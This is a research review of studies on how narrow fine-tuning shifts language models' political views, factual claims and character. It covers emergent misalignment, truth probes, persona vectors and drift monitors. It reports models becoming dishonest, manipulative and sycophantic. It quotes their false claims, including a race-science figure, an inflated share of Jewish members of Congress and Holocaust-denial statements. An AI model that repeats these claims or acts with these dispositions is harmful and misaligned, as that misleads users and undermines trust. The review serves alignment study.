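If a few right-leaning answers in the prompt had the same effect as training on 200 of them, the training might only bring out a character the model could already play. To test this, Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different sets of examples.

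On economics, prompting worked almost as well as fine-tuning. On the ten other topics, prompting with the left-leaning examples moved the model by an average of 0.15, about three quarters of the shift from fine-tuning. The right-leaning examples moved it by only −0.01, compared with about −0.2 from fine-tuning, and on criminal justice they moved it 0.11 to the left. Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting shows which way fine-tuning will shift the model, and that fine-tuning makes the shift larger. Their figures support this for left-leaning training but hardly at all for right-leaning training.

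The difference may be partly because GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a right-leaning prompt has to work against its earlier training. Fine-tuning can weaken the effects of that training by changing the weights, which a prompt leaves unchanged. The comparison is also uneven because the prompt contained five examples, while fine-tuning used 200, repeated four times each. A prompt with all 200 would show how much of the gap comes from the number of examples.

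### Opinions and empirical claims

Like the TwinViews scores, the lean score doesn't separate values from facts, so a shift of −0.32 on criminal justice could reflect either.

The training data also mix opinions with factual claims. The right-leaning answer about the tax base includes the claim that taxes on capital are especially costly to the economy, and the left-leaning answer includes the claim that recent reforms have taxed capital without massive avoidance. A model that repeated those claims would only have learned them from its training data. A new empirical claim on a subject the data didn't cover is better evidence of spillover.

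Graham and colleagues give several examples, the most striking from a model trained on the right-leaning economics answers rewritten in a chatty style. When they asked it about the work of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for writing about race and intelligence, it attributed 70 to 80 percent of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people to genes. That figure has no accepted scientific basis, and the original GPT-4.1 was dismissive when asked the same question.

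This is weak evidence of a changed factual belief. The prompt was leading, and Graham and colleagues don't report how often the model made the claim. The same model gave no extreme answers when asked "What do you think about Black people?" 20 times. If training had changed what the model represents as true about heredity, the change should also show up when the prompt doesn't mention Murray.

A cleaner example is a model trained on 100 short answers about musical taste, written in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who likes country music. When the model was asked a neutral question, what it thought about Jewish people, its answer included the claim that they make up 40 percent of Congress. The real figure is about 6 percent, so this is a plain factual error on a subject far from music.

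Even so, the model may have been repeating what a bigot would say without having lost the correct number. A neutrally worded question, such as "What percentage of members of Congress are Jewish?", would help to show whether it had. Graham and colleagues didn't ask questions of this kind or have the models judge a policy with the figures held fixed.

### Accurate content in an unscientific tone

Graham and colleagues ran a similar experiment with food safety, where the facts are less disputed. They wrote three sets of answers to 100 questions: scientific ones, false pseudoscientific ones, and accurate ones in the style of a glossy wellness magazine. The wellness answers still include the advice to keep the fridge below 40°F, but the wording is about keeping food "wholesome".

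They then wrote 40 messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as treating an illness with bleach, and scored how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (complete rejection). The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74. Training on the wellness answers lowered this to 0.58, while training on the plain scientific answers raised it to 0.82. Since both sets of answers are accurate, their tone probably caused the difference.

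But less pushback doesn't mean that the model now represents the user's belief as true. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the wellness model's reply began with "I hear how genuinely distressed you feel" and called the wish to act understandable. That is a bad answer, but it makes no claim about what 5G does, so a model could give it while still representing the user's theory as false.

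Pushback also varied for reasons unrelated to pseudoscience. It fell to 0.51 after training on right-leaning answers to practical business questions, which was lower than after training on the wellness answers. It rose to 0.82 after training on academic economics answers, whether they leaned right or left. A confident, helpful tone in the training answers seems to reduce pushback, and a scholarly tone seems to increase it, regardless of content.

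A second measure has a similar problem. A judge scored how credulous the models' answers were, from 0 to 1. The wellness model's score rose by 0.49 on health questions, but it also rose by 0.27 on questions about hobbies and games, where there is little to be credulous about. The judge was probably responding partly to tone.

Shi and colleagues' experiments on warmth provide better evidence that a model can keep its knowledge but stop acting on it. They fine-tuned three models on warm replies to the same kinds of questions as those in their tests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.74 on common misconceptions and 0.66 on trivia both before and after fine-tuning. But its score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, fell from 0.50 to 0.27. The other two models' MASK scores also fell, by 0.09 and 0.13, while their scores on misconceptions hardly changed. MASK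 had only 125 questions, so the smaller drops could be noise, but Llama's drop is too large for that.

### The limits of an arithmetic test

Graham and colleagues say that fine-tuning preserved their models' general capabilities, based on results from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. GPT-4.1 solved 94.6 percent of them before fine-tuning, and all but one of the fine-tuned models scored within one percentage point of that.

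The right-trained model can still solve problems that take several steps, which is good evidence that its political answers don't come from general damage to the network. But this is almost no evidence about what it believes on contested facts. A model could come to believe that immigrants commit most crimes or that vaccines are useless and still solve arithmetic word problems. For example, the model that gave the false figure for Congress scored 95.5 percent, slightly better than the original.

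The exception is the model trained on false food claims, whose GSM8K score fell by 16.2 points. The false content is a more likely cause than the model's ideological shift. Graham and colleagues suggest that severe ideological shifts and loss of capability go together, but the country-music model was about as extreme on prompts about far-right ideas and its score didn't fall. Training on false claims may have taught the model to answer carelessly, or to play someone who trusts intuition over calculation. In either case, a fall on GSM8K can be a sign that something has gone wrong, but we can't conclude from a steady score that the model's facts are intact.

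A broader knowledge test would help, but it can still miss factual errors that fine-tuning introduces. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the published version of the earlier study of warmth, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested five warm models on GSM8K and MMLU. Four performed about as well as before on both tests, while the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Yet across four other sets of questions, on trivia, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad.

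All these questions have correct answers, so the gap isn't about taste. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth changes how a model trades accuracy against other aims when it writes freely, and that multiple-choice exams don't detect this change. As a control, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Fine-tuning alone therefore didn't cause the errors in these models, although Shi and colleagues saw losses after training on replies left in their original tone.

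The most direct way to see how political fine-tuning affects factual claims is to check the claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) checked 466,769 claims that models made while trying to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. A model with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. In total, 81 percent of the claims counted as accurate.

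Training Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points. So fine-tuning on political conversations doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. But these conversations included arguments for both liberal and conservative positions, so the experiment doesn't show what training on only one side would do.

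Hackenburg and colleagues also tried generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one that a reward model rated most persuasive. This lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Selecting among replies doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't have changed the factual world model either. If a model's writing becomes less accurate, that alone doesn't show that its beliefs have changed.

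The same method would work on the answers that Graham and colleagues collected. A researcher could extract the empirical claims from the right-trained, left-trained and balanced models' answers, check each one, and count the errors that favour the right and the left separately. If training on a viewpoint distorts facts, the errors of the right-trained and left-trained models should favour opposite sides.

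### Sports teams and old bird names

Fine-tuning on data with political associations does not always shift a model's political views. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on about 100 examples in which the model names its favourite sports team. One version of the dataset used teams from the American South, and the other used teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and asked both models to rate their support for nine causes and parties from 0 to 9.

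Both fine-tuned models changed a good deal, but mostly in the same way. The original model almost always rated gay marriage 9, while both fine-tuned models occasionally rated it 1. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. Their ratings were also more spread out. The original model had put over 95 percent of the probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions.

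When Terry prompted the models to explain their unusual ratings, they often failed to. After the southern model rated gay marriage 1, its explanation was sometimes that it didn't support gay marriage, sometimes that the rating should have been 9, and sometimes that marriage equality is a human right. The coastal model's explanation for one rating of abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Much of the change in ratings therefore looks like damage to the models. Terry also suggests that the models had learned to express opinions at all, since the original model usually responds that it has none.

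The southern and coastal models shifted in the same direction after opposite training, so something their datasets share must have caused the shift. Without the coastal model for comparison, the southern model's new support for gun rights would have seemed to confirm the prediction. Training a third model to name favourite colours would show whether sport contributed to the shift.

Musical taste may have shifted a model's politics when sport didn't because the models and training settings differed, or because the data imply different things about the speaker. The country-music answers include attitudes, such as a preference for lyrics that "aren't filthy", and they fit one recognisable person. In Terry's data, the answers to the same question name nearly 100 different favourite teams, which don't fit any one real fan. On the persona account, such data give the model no particular character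 to adopt.

Results from another of Graham and colleagues' datasets fit this reading. After they trained GPT-4.1 on the opinions of a snobbish classical music lover, the model moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) but slightly to the left on the environment (+0.08), as a certain kind of professor might. Similarly, the model trained on right-wing economic opinions endorsed race science when a prompt presented it academically but resisted conspiracy theories.

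*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, is the clearest case of narrow training that changes factual answers. In it, a model trained on outdated bird names gave the number of American states as 38. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues count six such datasets in Betley and colleagues' work, whose side effects include a pro-Israel slant and characters from other eras.

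Such effects are hard to predict. Ye and colleagues generated thousands of ordinary-looking datasets with hidden side effects and showed 64 of them to machine-learning researchers. The researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86 percent.

It may be easier to predict how *far* a known effect will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a trained persona appears outside its training domain often follows from the rate inside it:

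Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the two domains. For example, if *a* were −1 and *b* were 1, a persona that appeared in 50 percent of economics answers would appear in 16 percent of health answers, and one that appeared in 84 percent of economics answers would appear in 50 percent of health answers. Two common ways of restraining fine-tuning reduced the spread mainly by reducing how much the model learned.

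The bird-name experiment shows that a change of persona can also change the facts a model states, including facts that nobody disputes today. But the training concerned names and expressed no political or moral view, so it isn't an example of a stance changing a fact. It's also unclear whether the network lost the modern number of states or only stopped giving it. To find out, one could tell the model that the year is 2026 and ask again, or apply a truth probe to the fine-tuned network.

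## When a model is trained into another worldview, does its inner sense of truth move?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black applied truth probes to models trained to play historical figures. Ordinary training on a figure's replies changed what the models said but hardly changed what the probes read as true. Training that causes emergent misalignment changed both, mainly for claims about atrocities.

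### What Darwin would have believed

The study needed characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus in known ways. Sturgeon and colleagues chose 15, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Richard Nixon and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 120 statements of each of four kinds, shown here for Darwin:

| | Darwin would have agreed | Darwin would have disagreed |
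|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift. |

The main comparison is between falsehoods Darwin believed and falsehoods he didn't. The two kinds cover similar topics and had similar probe scores in the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B. If training Llama to be Darwin raises the score for the aether but not for the Sun orbiting the Earth, the training has moved Darwin's beliefs specifically towards "true". If both scores rise, the training may only have raised the probe's scores for falsehoods in general.

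Raw probe scores have no natural unit, so Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled them. If *w·x* is a statement's raw score, *f* is the average for statements known to be false and *t* is the average for statements known to be true, the rescaled score is

*z* = (*w·x* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

After rescaling, a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. For example, if their raw scores are *f* = −3 and *t* = 5, a statement whose raw score rises from −3 to −1 has a rescaled score that rises from 0 to 0.25, a *lift* of 0.25.

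They also tested behaviour in two ways. In the first, the model asserted a falsehood, the user replied that many experts disagree, and a second model judged whether the first defended the claim, hedged or backed down. In the second, the user asked a question whose answer should depend on the claim. For the claim about the aether, for instance, the user might ask whether light can cross completely empty space.

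### Playing a character

Sturgeon and colleagues created the characters in four ways. They told the model in a prompt who it was, gave it up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, or fine-tuned it on the character's answers to 300 questions, such as whether people can truly change. The fourth and most thorough method, from *Open Character Training* (2025), has three stages: writing a constitution for the character, training the model on pairs of better and worse replies, and fine-tuning it on text in which it reflects on itself.

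The table gives the main results for fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The last row covers a different set of falsehoods, described later.

| Training | Lift of falsehoods | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Character's replies | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

After fine-tuning on a character's replies, 98 percent of answers were judged to be in character, but the commitment to the character's beliefs was shallow. The Darwin model stated that the aether carries light, but after a mild challenge it replied "I confess I am no physicist" and withdrew the claim.

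Backing down could partly be good acting, since the instructions for the training data described Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, but modesty can't be the whole explanation. The same 15 models defended 65 percent of the true statements their characters would have accepted and 14 percent of the false ones. They defended only 0.5 percent of the falsehoods their characters would have rejected. So the character affected which falsehoods a model defended, but whether a statement was true mattered much more.

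This fits the idea that stance training can change the persona a model speaks as without changing the underlying network's factual world model. Beliefs supplied in a prompt are similarly weak. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models abandon these beliefs when a user pushes back over several turns, even if they were trained to take facts from the prompt.

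Open Character Training raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed and lowered the scores of modern truths the character's era rejected, such as continental drift. The lighter methods caused no significant fall in the scores of modern truths. Someone who held Darwin's worldview would accept the aether and doubt continental drift, so both changes together are better evidence of a new worldview than one alone. The models trained with Open Character Training also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

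The lift of 0.12 is probably an underestimate because it was measured at layer 30. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain statements but applied them to text in chat format, and in Llama, probes trained this way were no better than chance on chat text between layers 24 and 30. At layer 56, they had an AUROC of 0.92. The lift from Open Character Training at that layer was 0.20, and fine-tuning on replies showed no clear lift.

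These lifts are also relative. The 0.12 is the change for falsehoods the character believed minus the change for falsehoods the character rejected. In Llama, taking on a character by prompting or ordinary fine-tuning lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement, including true ones, but the scores of the character's false beliefs fell least. So a positive figure doesn't mean the score for the aether went up.

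Some of the effect of prompting didn't depend on describing the right person. In Llama, biographical facts about the right person protected that person's false beliefs by 0.88 on the raw scale. Facts about other historical people protected them by 0.67, and encyclopedia facts about no one in particular by 0.33. The protection required the right biography only in the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

### Emergent misalignment

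Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the fine-tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

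Models trained on these different datasets seem to change internally in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in separately trained models, and could use them to suppress misbehaviour across models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) ranked the attention heads in three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by how much each moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

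Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output. Misaligned answers fell from 51 to 13 percent in the financial version, from 42 to 11 percent in the sports version and from 39 to 23 percent in the medical version. Replacing random heads in the same layers made little difference. The test used only nine prompts, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

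Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists *before* the harmful training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. Since only the description changed, differences in activations reflected the described speaker. These differences gave largely the same small group of directions in four unrelated subject areas.

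Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Both results support the persona account. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, which may partly explain why the misaligned answers disappeared.

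Another result fits the persona account less well. Nadaf trained the same model on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. Presenting the code as material for a security course had reduced misalignment in Betley and colleagues' experiments, but it didn't in Nadaf's. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8 percent of the time with that framing and 1.8 to 5.2 percent without it. The effect of implied intent may therefore depend on the model.

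Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found more support for this explanation in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened dictionary features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with a single feature could make up to 62 percent of its answers misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a rival explanation, in which fine-tuning erodes the earlier safety training and the model drifts back towards its unaligned state. The two processes could produce the same behaviour through different changes in the activations.

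### Which falsehoods moved

Sturgeon and colleagues tested versions of three models that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. They used 200 pairs of true and false statements in each of 13 categories. The table gives the lift of the false statements in eight of those categories. The 0.28 reported for Llama is the average of the first two categories in the table.

| False statements | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B |
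|---|---|---|---|
| Denying atrocities | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Praising those who committed them | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Pseudoscientific hierarchies | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Dismissing kindness | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Endorsing crime | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Endorsing violence | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Simple facts | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

The denial category includes the claim that Auschwitz served only as a labour camp. This is a factual claim about history, and medical advice gives no reason to accept it. Its higher score is evidence that the training also changed how the network represents facts, which the separability view doesn't predict.

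The praise category is weaker evidence, because "visionary leader" is mostly a value judgment. Denial rose much more than endorsement of violence, which is surprising because one might expect training that makes a model malicious to change its values first. One possible reason is that the probe, which was trained on facts, works poorly on claims such as "torture is legitimate".

Wording might explain part of the rise in scores for denials, since many of them contain "not" and truth probes can confuse negation with falsehood. But the statements of praise are mostly affirmative, and their scores rose almost as much in Llama.

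The spillover has limits. A false statement that began at 0 and rose by 0.28 would still be closer to "false" than to "true". Simple claims, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, hardly moved in Llama or Qwen 3. But the boundary is less clean than the paper's summary suggests. In Qwen 2.5, the two sets of factual controls rose by 0.08 and 0.11. In Llama, statements dismissing kindness, also meant as controls, rose by 0.12. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on all three harmful advice datasets, the rise for atrocities reached 0.51, but part of that was a general shift that also raised the controls.

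Bad medical advice is full of false claims, so the cause could be training on falsehoods rather than a change of character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training on false answers can produce misalignment, especially when the model still represents the truth. Insecure code helps separate the two explanations because it makes no claims about history or medicine. A Qwen 2.5 model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.3 percent of the time, yet the score for denying atrocities rose by 0.23. This favours a change of character, though not to a simple villain, because the scores for betrayal and for AI dominating humans fell by more than 0.3.

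When challenged, the misaligned Llama defended 56 percent of its falsehoods but only 35 percent of ordinary truths, whereas the original model defended truths more readily. General stubbornness would not produce that difference. But the misaligned models also defended false claims about ordinary facts at high rates, even where the probe had barely moved. Across the 13 categories, lift was only weakly related to how often a model defended its claims, and unrelated to whether it reasoned consistently from them. A model's willingness to defend a claim is therefore poor evidence that it represents the claim as true.

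The probe and the behaviour agreed somewhat better for the historical characters. The models defended about 7 percent of false beliefs that scored one standard deviation below average on the probe, and 27 percent of those that scored one standard deviation above.

The amount of training doesn't explain why misalignment went deeper than role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 replies in the voice of Ada Lovelace, with the same settings and number of examples as the medical training. The Lovelace model defended 3 percent of the false beliefs of her era, while the misaligned model defended 46 percent of its own falsehoods. The Lovelace model's lift was also smaller. They suggest that ordinary character training selects a role the model already contains, while harmful training changes its worldview. Nadaf's results complicate that contrast, because the reckless character was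 also in the model before training.

### When the truth direction turns

The misaligned models needed new probes because their truth directions had turned. In Llama, the directions before and after training had a cosine of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. In a toy network, suppose false statements average (0, 0) before and after training, while the average for true statements moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). If training moves a claim halfway from the false average to the new true average, the claim ends up at (0.3, 0.4). A new probe scores it 0.5, but the old probe uses only the first coordinate and scores it 0.3.

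A model can keep its knowledge even when its truth direction turns. With new probes, Sturgeon and colleagues could still separate true from false statements almost perfectly (AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99), but along a different direction.

A retrained probe may pick up something other than truth, such as the topic, so Sturgeon and colleagues also scored the misaligned models with the old probe and the old scale. The lift for denial grew from 0.29 to 0.48 in Llama, and it also grew in both Qwen models, so retraining the probe didn't create the effect. The larger figures aren't necessarily more accurate, because the old scale also picks up any shift common to all statements.

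Open Character Training gave the opposite result. In Llama, the old probe and scale measured a lift of only 0.04, compared with 0.20 for new probes. Keeping the old direction but resetting 0 and 1 using the trained model's own false and true statements gave a lift of 0.39. The old scale had understated the lift, much as in the toy network, where true statements score only 0.6 on the old probe. Removing the direction that distinguishes a character's beliefs from other falsehoods left 61 percent of the lift, so topic alone doesn't explain it. The lower scores for modern truths are less certain, because they did not appear with the old probe in Llama.

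The paper gives two cosines for ordinary character fine-tuning, 0.97 and 0.82. The 0.97 figure comes from layer 30 and averages over 30 characters, some of them fictional or living. The 0.82 figure covers the 15 historical characters and is reported with the results for layer 56. The difference in layer most likely explains the gap, though the choice of characters may contribute.

Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the cosine of 0.97 with the misaligned Llama's 0.58. But the 0.58 comes from layer 56, so it is fairer to compare it with 0.82, which narrows the contrast from 14 degrees against 55 to 35 degrees against 55. Open Character Training turned the truth direction further, to a cosine of 0.40 (about 66 degrees), yet it produced a smaller lift than emergent misalignment. The angle is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's beliefs have changed.

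### Belief or a permanent role?

Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The aether is a more plausible falsehood than the simple ones used to train the probes, and the probes may measure something else when applied to it. Harmful training could likewise make Holocaust denial a more likely continuation without making the network represent it as true.

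Role-play can also produce the same selective pattern without training. Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which a model claims to have spiritual powers based on chakras. On questions about chakras, accuracy fell from 78 percent to zero and the factuality probe's scores reversed. On basic science questions, accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 percent and the probe's scores held up. The weights did not change, so a large shift confined to certain topics doesn't necessarily mean that a network has lost its knowledge of what is true.

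This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that prompts have little effect. The difference may come from what the prompts contain. A biography of Darwin doesn't mention the aether, whereas in the chakra conversation the model appears to have made the disputed claims itself. Emergent misalignment could then be a role that training has made permanent, with the truth still available in the model.

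Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, show how a network might keep track of both what someone believes and what is true. They gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then asked either what colour Anna believed the cup was or what colour it really was. Models with 7 billion parameters could usually answer both questions, while those with 3 billion generally could not track who had seen what.

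To find where the model stores the colour, Steele and colleagues copied a small part of its activations from a text with one colour into a text with another, and the answer changed to the copied colour. The part that controlled Anna's colour also controlled the real colour, with 87 to 95 percent of the effect carrying over. They call this part a *slot* because it holds a value without determining whether it is a belief or a fact.

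The model chooses between Anna's view and reality later, at the end of the question. At that point, Steele and colleagues copied in activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. A model that would have given the cup's real colour then always gave the colour Anna believed it was, never the colour from the other text. The copied activations had switched the model from reporting reality to reporting Anna's belief, without supplying a new answer. Steele and colleagues call this mechanism a *router*, and found largely separate routers for belief and reality. Removing the reality router from OLMo-2 7B cut its accuracy on the real colour from 100 to 2 percent.

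If models handle a trained character's beliefs the same way, training could change which view a question retrieves without changing the stored facts. But the experiment used only short texts about colours and a few materials, in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Anna's belief is also written in the prompt, whereas a fact about Auschwitz is stored in the weights, and nobody has shown that the same routers handle both.

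### Persona-model collapse

Harmful training may also weaken a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked four models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose an end of the scale 73 percent of the time, up from 19 percent before the training. Training on secure code instead raised the figure to 48 percent.

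The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question ten times while playing the same person. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by 75 percent on average, but it also fell by 60 percent after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning on code rather than from harmful content in the code. None of the four models showed a detectable loss on MMLU.

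Costa and Vicente then recorded one large Qwen model's activations for 1,000 characters and measured how many directions the differences between them occupied. If λ is the variance along each direction, their measure is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The measure is 4 for four directions with equal variance, and about 1.7 if one of them has nine times the variance of each of the others. In the last layer, it was 10.5 percent lower in the insecure model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure model's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point. This model's writing also became much less coherent after either kind of code training, so the evidence from its activations is modest.

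Other evidence also counts against the idea that harmful training produces a single, coherent misaligned persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained separate versions of a model on six harmful datasets and asked each whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 percent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security and legal data always chose the aligned one, though they also gave many harmful answers. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles.

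Sturgeon and colleagues found a lift for denying atrocities after training on either medical advice or insecure code, so the lift may not require a model that describes itself as misaligned. It could also come from collapse, meaning the network became worse at separating what a bigot would say from what is true, without adopting the bigot's worldview. If so, a misaligned model should also do worse at telling Anna's belief from the real colour of the cup. A model that had adopted a new worldview, or was playing a permanent role, should still be able to tell them apart.

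## Does training a model on false facts change its values?

Training a model to give wrong answers can make it misaligned even when the answers are harmless, such as arithmetic mistakes. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues found that models trained on a single false fact became most misaligned when they stated the falsehood but still represented the truth internally. The researchers suspect that this conflict causes the misalignment, but most of their results also fit the simpler explanation that the models learned to play a liar.

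### Five grades of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, write wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They asked it three times to make each answer more wrong. Another model scored how wrong every answer was from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five grades. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen on each grade, and control copies on correct answers. The training data contained only the questions and confident answers, without the instruction to be wrong.

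Samples from a smaller Qwen model illustrate the grades. For a maths problem whose answer is 108, the mildest wrong answer is 110 and the middle one is 324. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest is Madrid, the middle one is London, and the worst is that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Madrid is no closer to the truth than London, so for trivia the grades seem to measure absurdity as much as error.

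The fine-tuned models then answered questions unrelated to their training. In maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent after the mildest training to over 60 percent after the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The correlations were stronger than 0.8 on the questions Betley and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment, and stronger than 0.7 on a set from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

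Five grades give only five points per subject, and chance would produce a correlation of 0.8 among five points about one time in ten. But the pattern held in all four subjects and in two other models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. General damage to the model doesn't explain it either, because scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell only slightly after some of the trivia training, and the drops didn't grow with the degree of wrongness.

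The models also seemed to keep their knowledge. On multiple-choice questions that offered the true answer and one answer from each wrong grade, they still preferred the true one, although their free-form answers were about as wrong as their training data. This may only mean that the habit of answering wrongly, which they learned in full sentences, didn't carry over to picking a letter.

### Measuring a change of character

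To see which traits had changed, the researchers used *persona vectors*, directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how to find one: prompt a model to show a trait, prompt it to suppress the trait, and contrast the activations. The drift caused by fine-tuning is then

drift = (*m*′ − *m*) / *s*

where *m* is the average position of the original model's answers along the vector, *m*′ is the average for the fine-tuned model, and *s* is the usual spread. If the average moves from 0.2 to 0.8 and the spread is 0.3, the drift is 2.

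In their answers to 50 neutral questions, the models trained on wrong answers drifted most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and they drifted further when the training data was more wrong. These may be parts of a single change, since *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measured drift on seven traits and found that one combination of them accounted for about 79 percent of the variation between checkpoints.

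Despite this limitation, the monitor can still catch harmful training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that it separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly on three kinds of data not used to build it. The limitation matters more to anyone who wants to know whether a model has become dishonest in particular or just worse in general.

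### One false fact at a time

Training a chatbot on absurd trivia is unrealistic, but developers do update models when the world changes. A true update contradicts the old fact the model learned, just as a falsehood would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they changed one fact at a time. They started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 whose true version the original Qwen clearly represented as true. Some were about recent events, such as the Brexit referendum and Germany's 2024 cannabis law, and others were about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean.

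The researchers wrote 120 questions for each fact. The Brexit questions ranged from a request for a school newsletter article to a request for help planning a weekend in Paris. Qwen answered them under two kinds of instruction. In the *instructed* version, the researchers told Qwen to answer incorrectly, based on the false claim that Remain won, and never to admit that the claim was false. In the *immersive* version, they described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told Qwen that it knew this was true. They removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the two datasets made the same false claim and differed only in any traces the instructions had left in the answers.

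A truth probe then measured how much of the original belief survived:

*b* = (*T* − *F*) / *s*

*T* is the average probe score for statements of the true fact, *F* is the average for the false version, and *s* is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. If *T* is 3, *F* is 1 and *s* is 2, the surviving belief *b* is 1, and the true version still scores higher than the false one. If training swaps the two scores, *b* becomes −1.

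All the models trained on instructed answers stated the false fact, but those that retained more belief in the true fact were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the AISI set. Immersive training produced less misalignment than instructed answers for all 12 facts on Betley and colleagues' questions and for 11 on the AISI set, where there was no difference for mitochondria. The gap was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and was almost zero for three of the news events.

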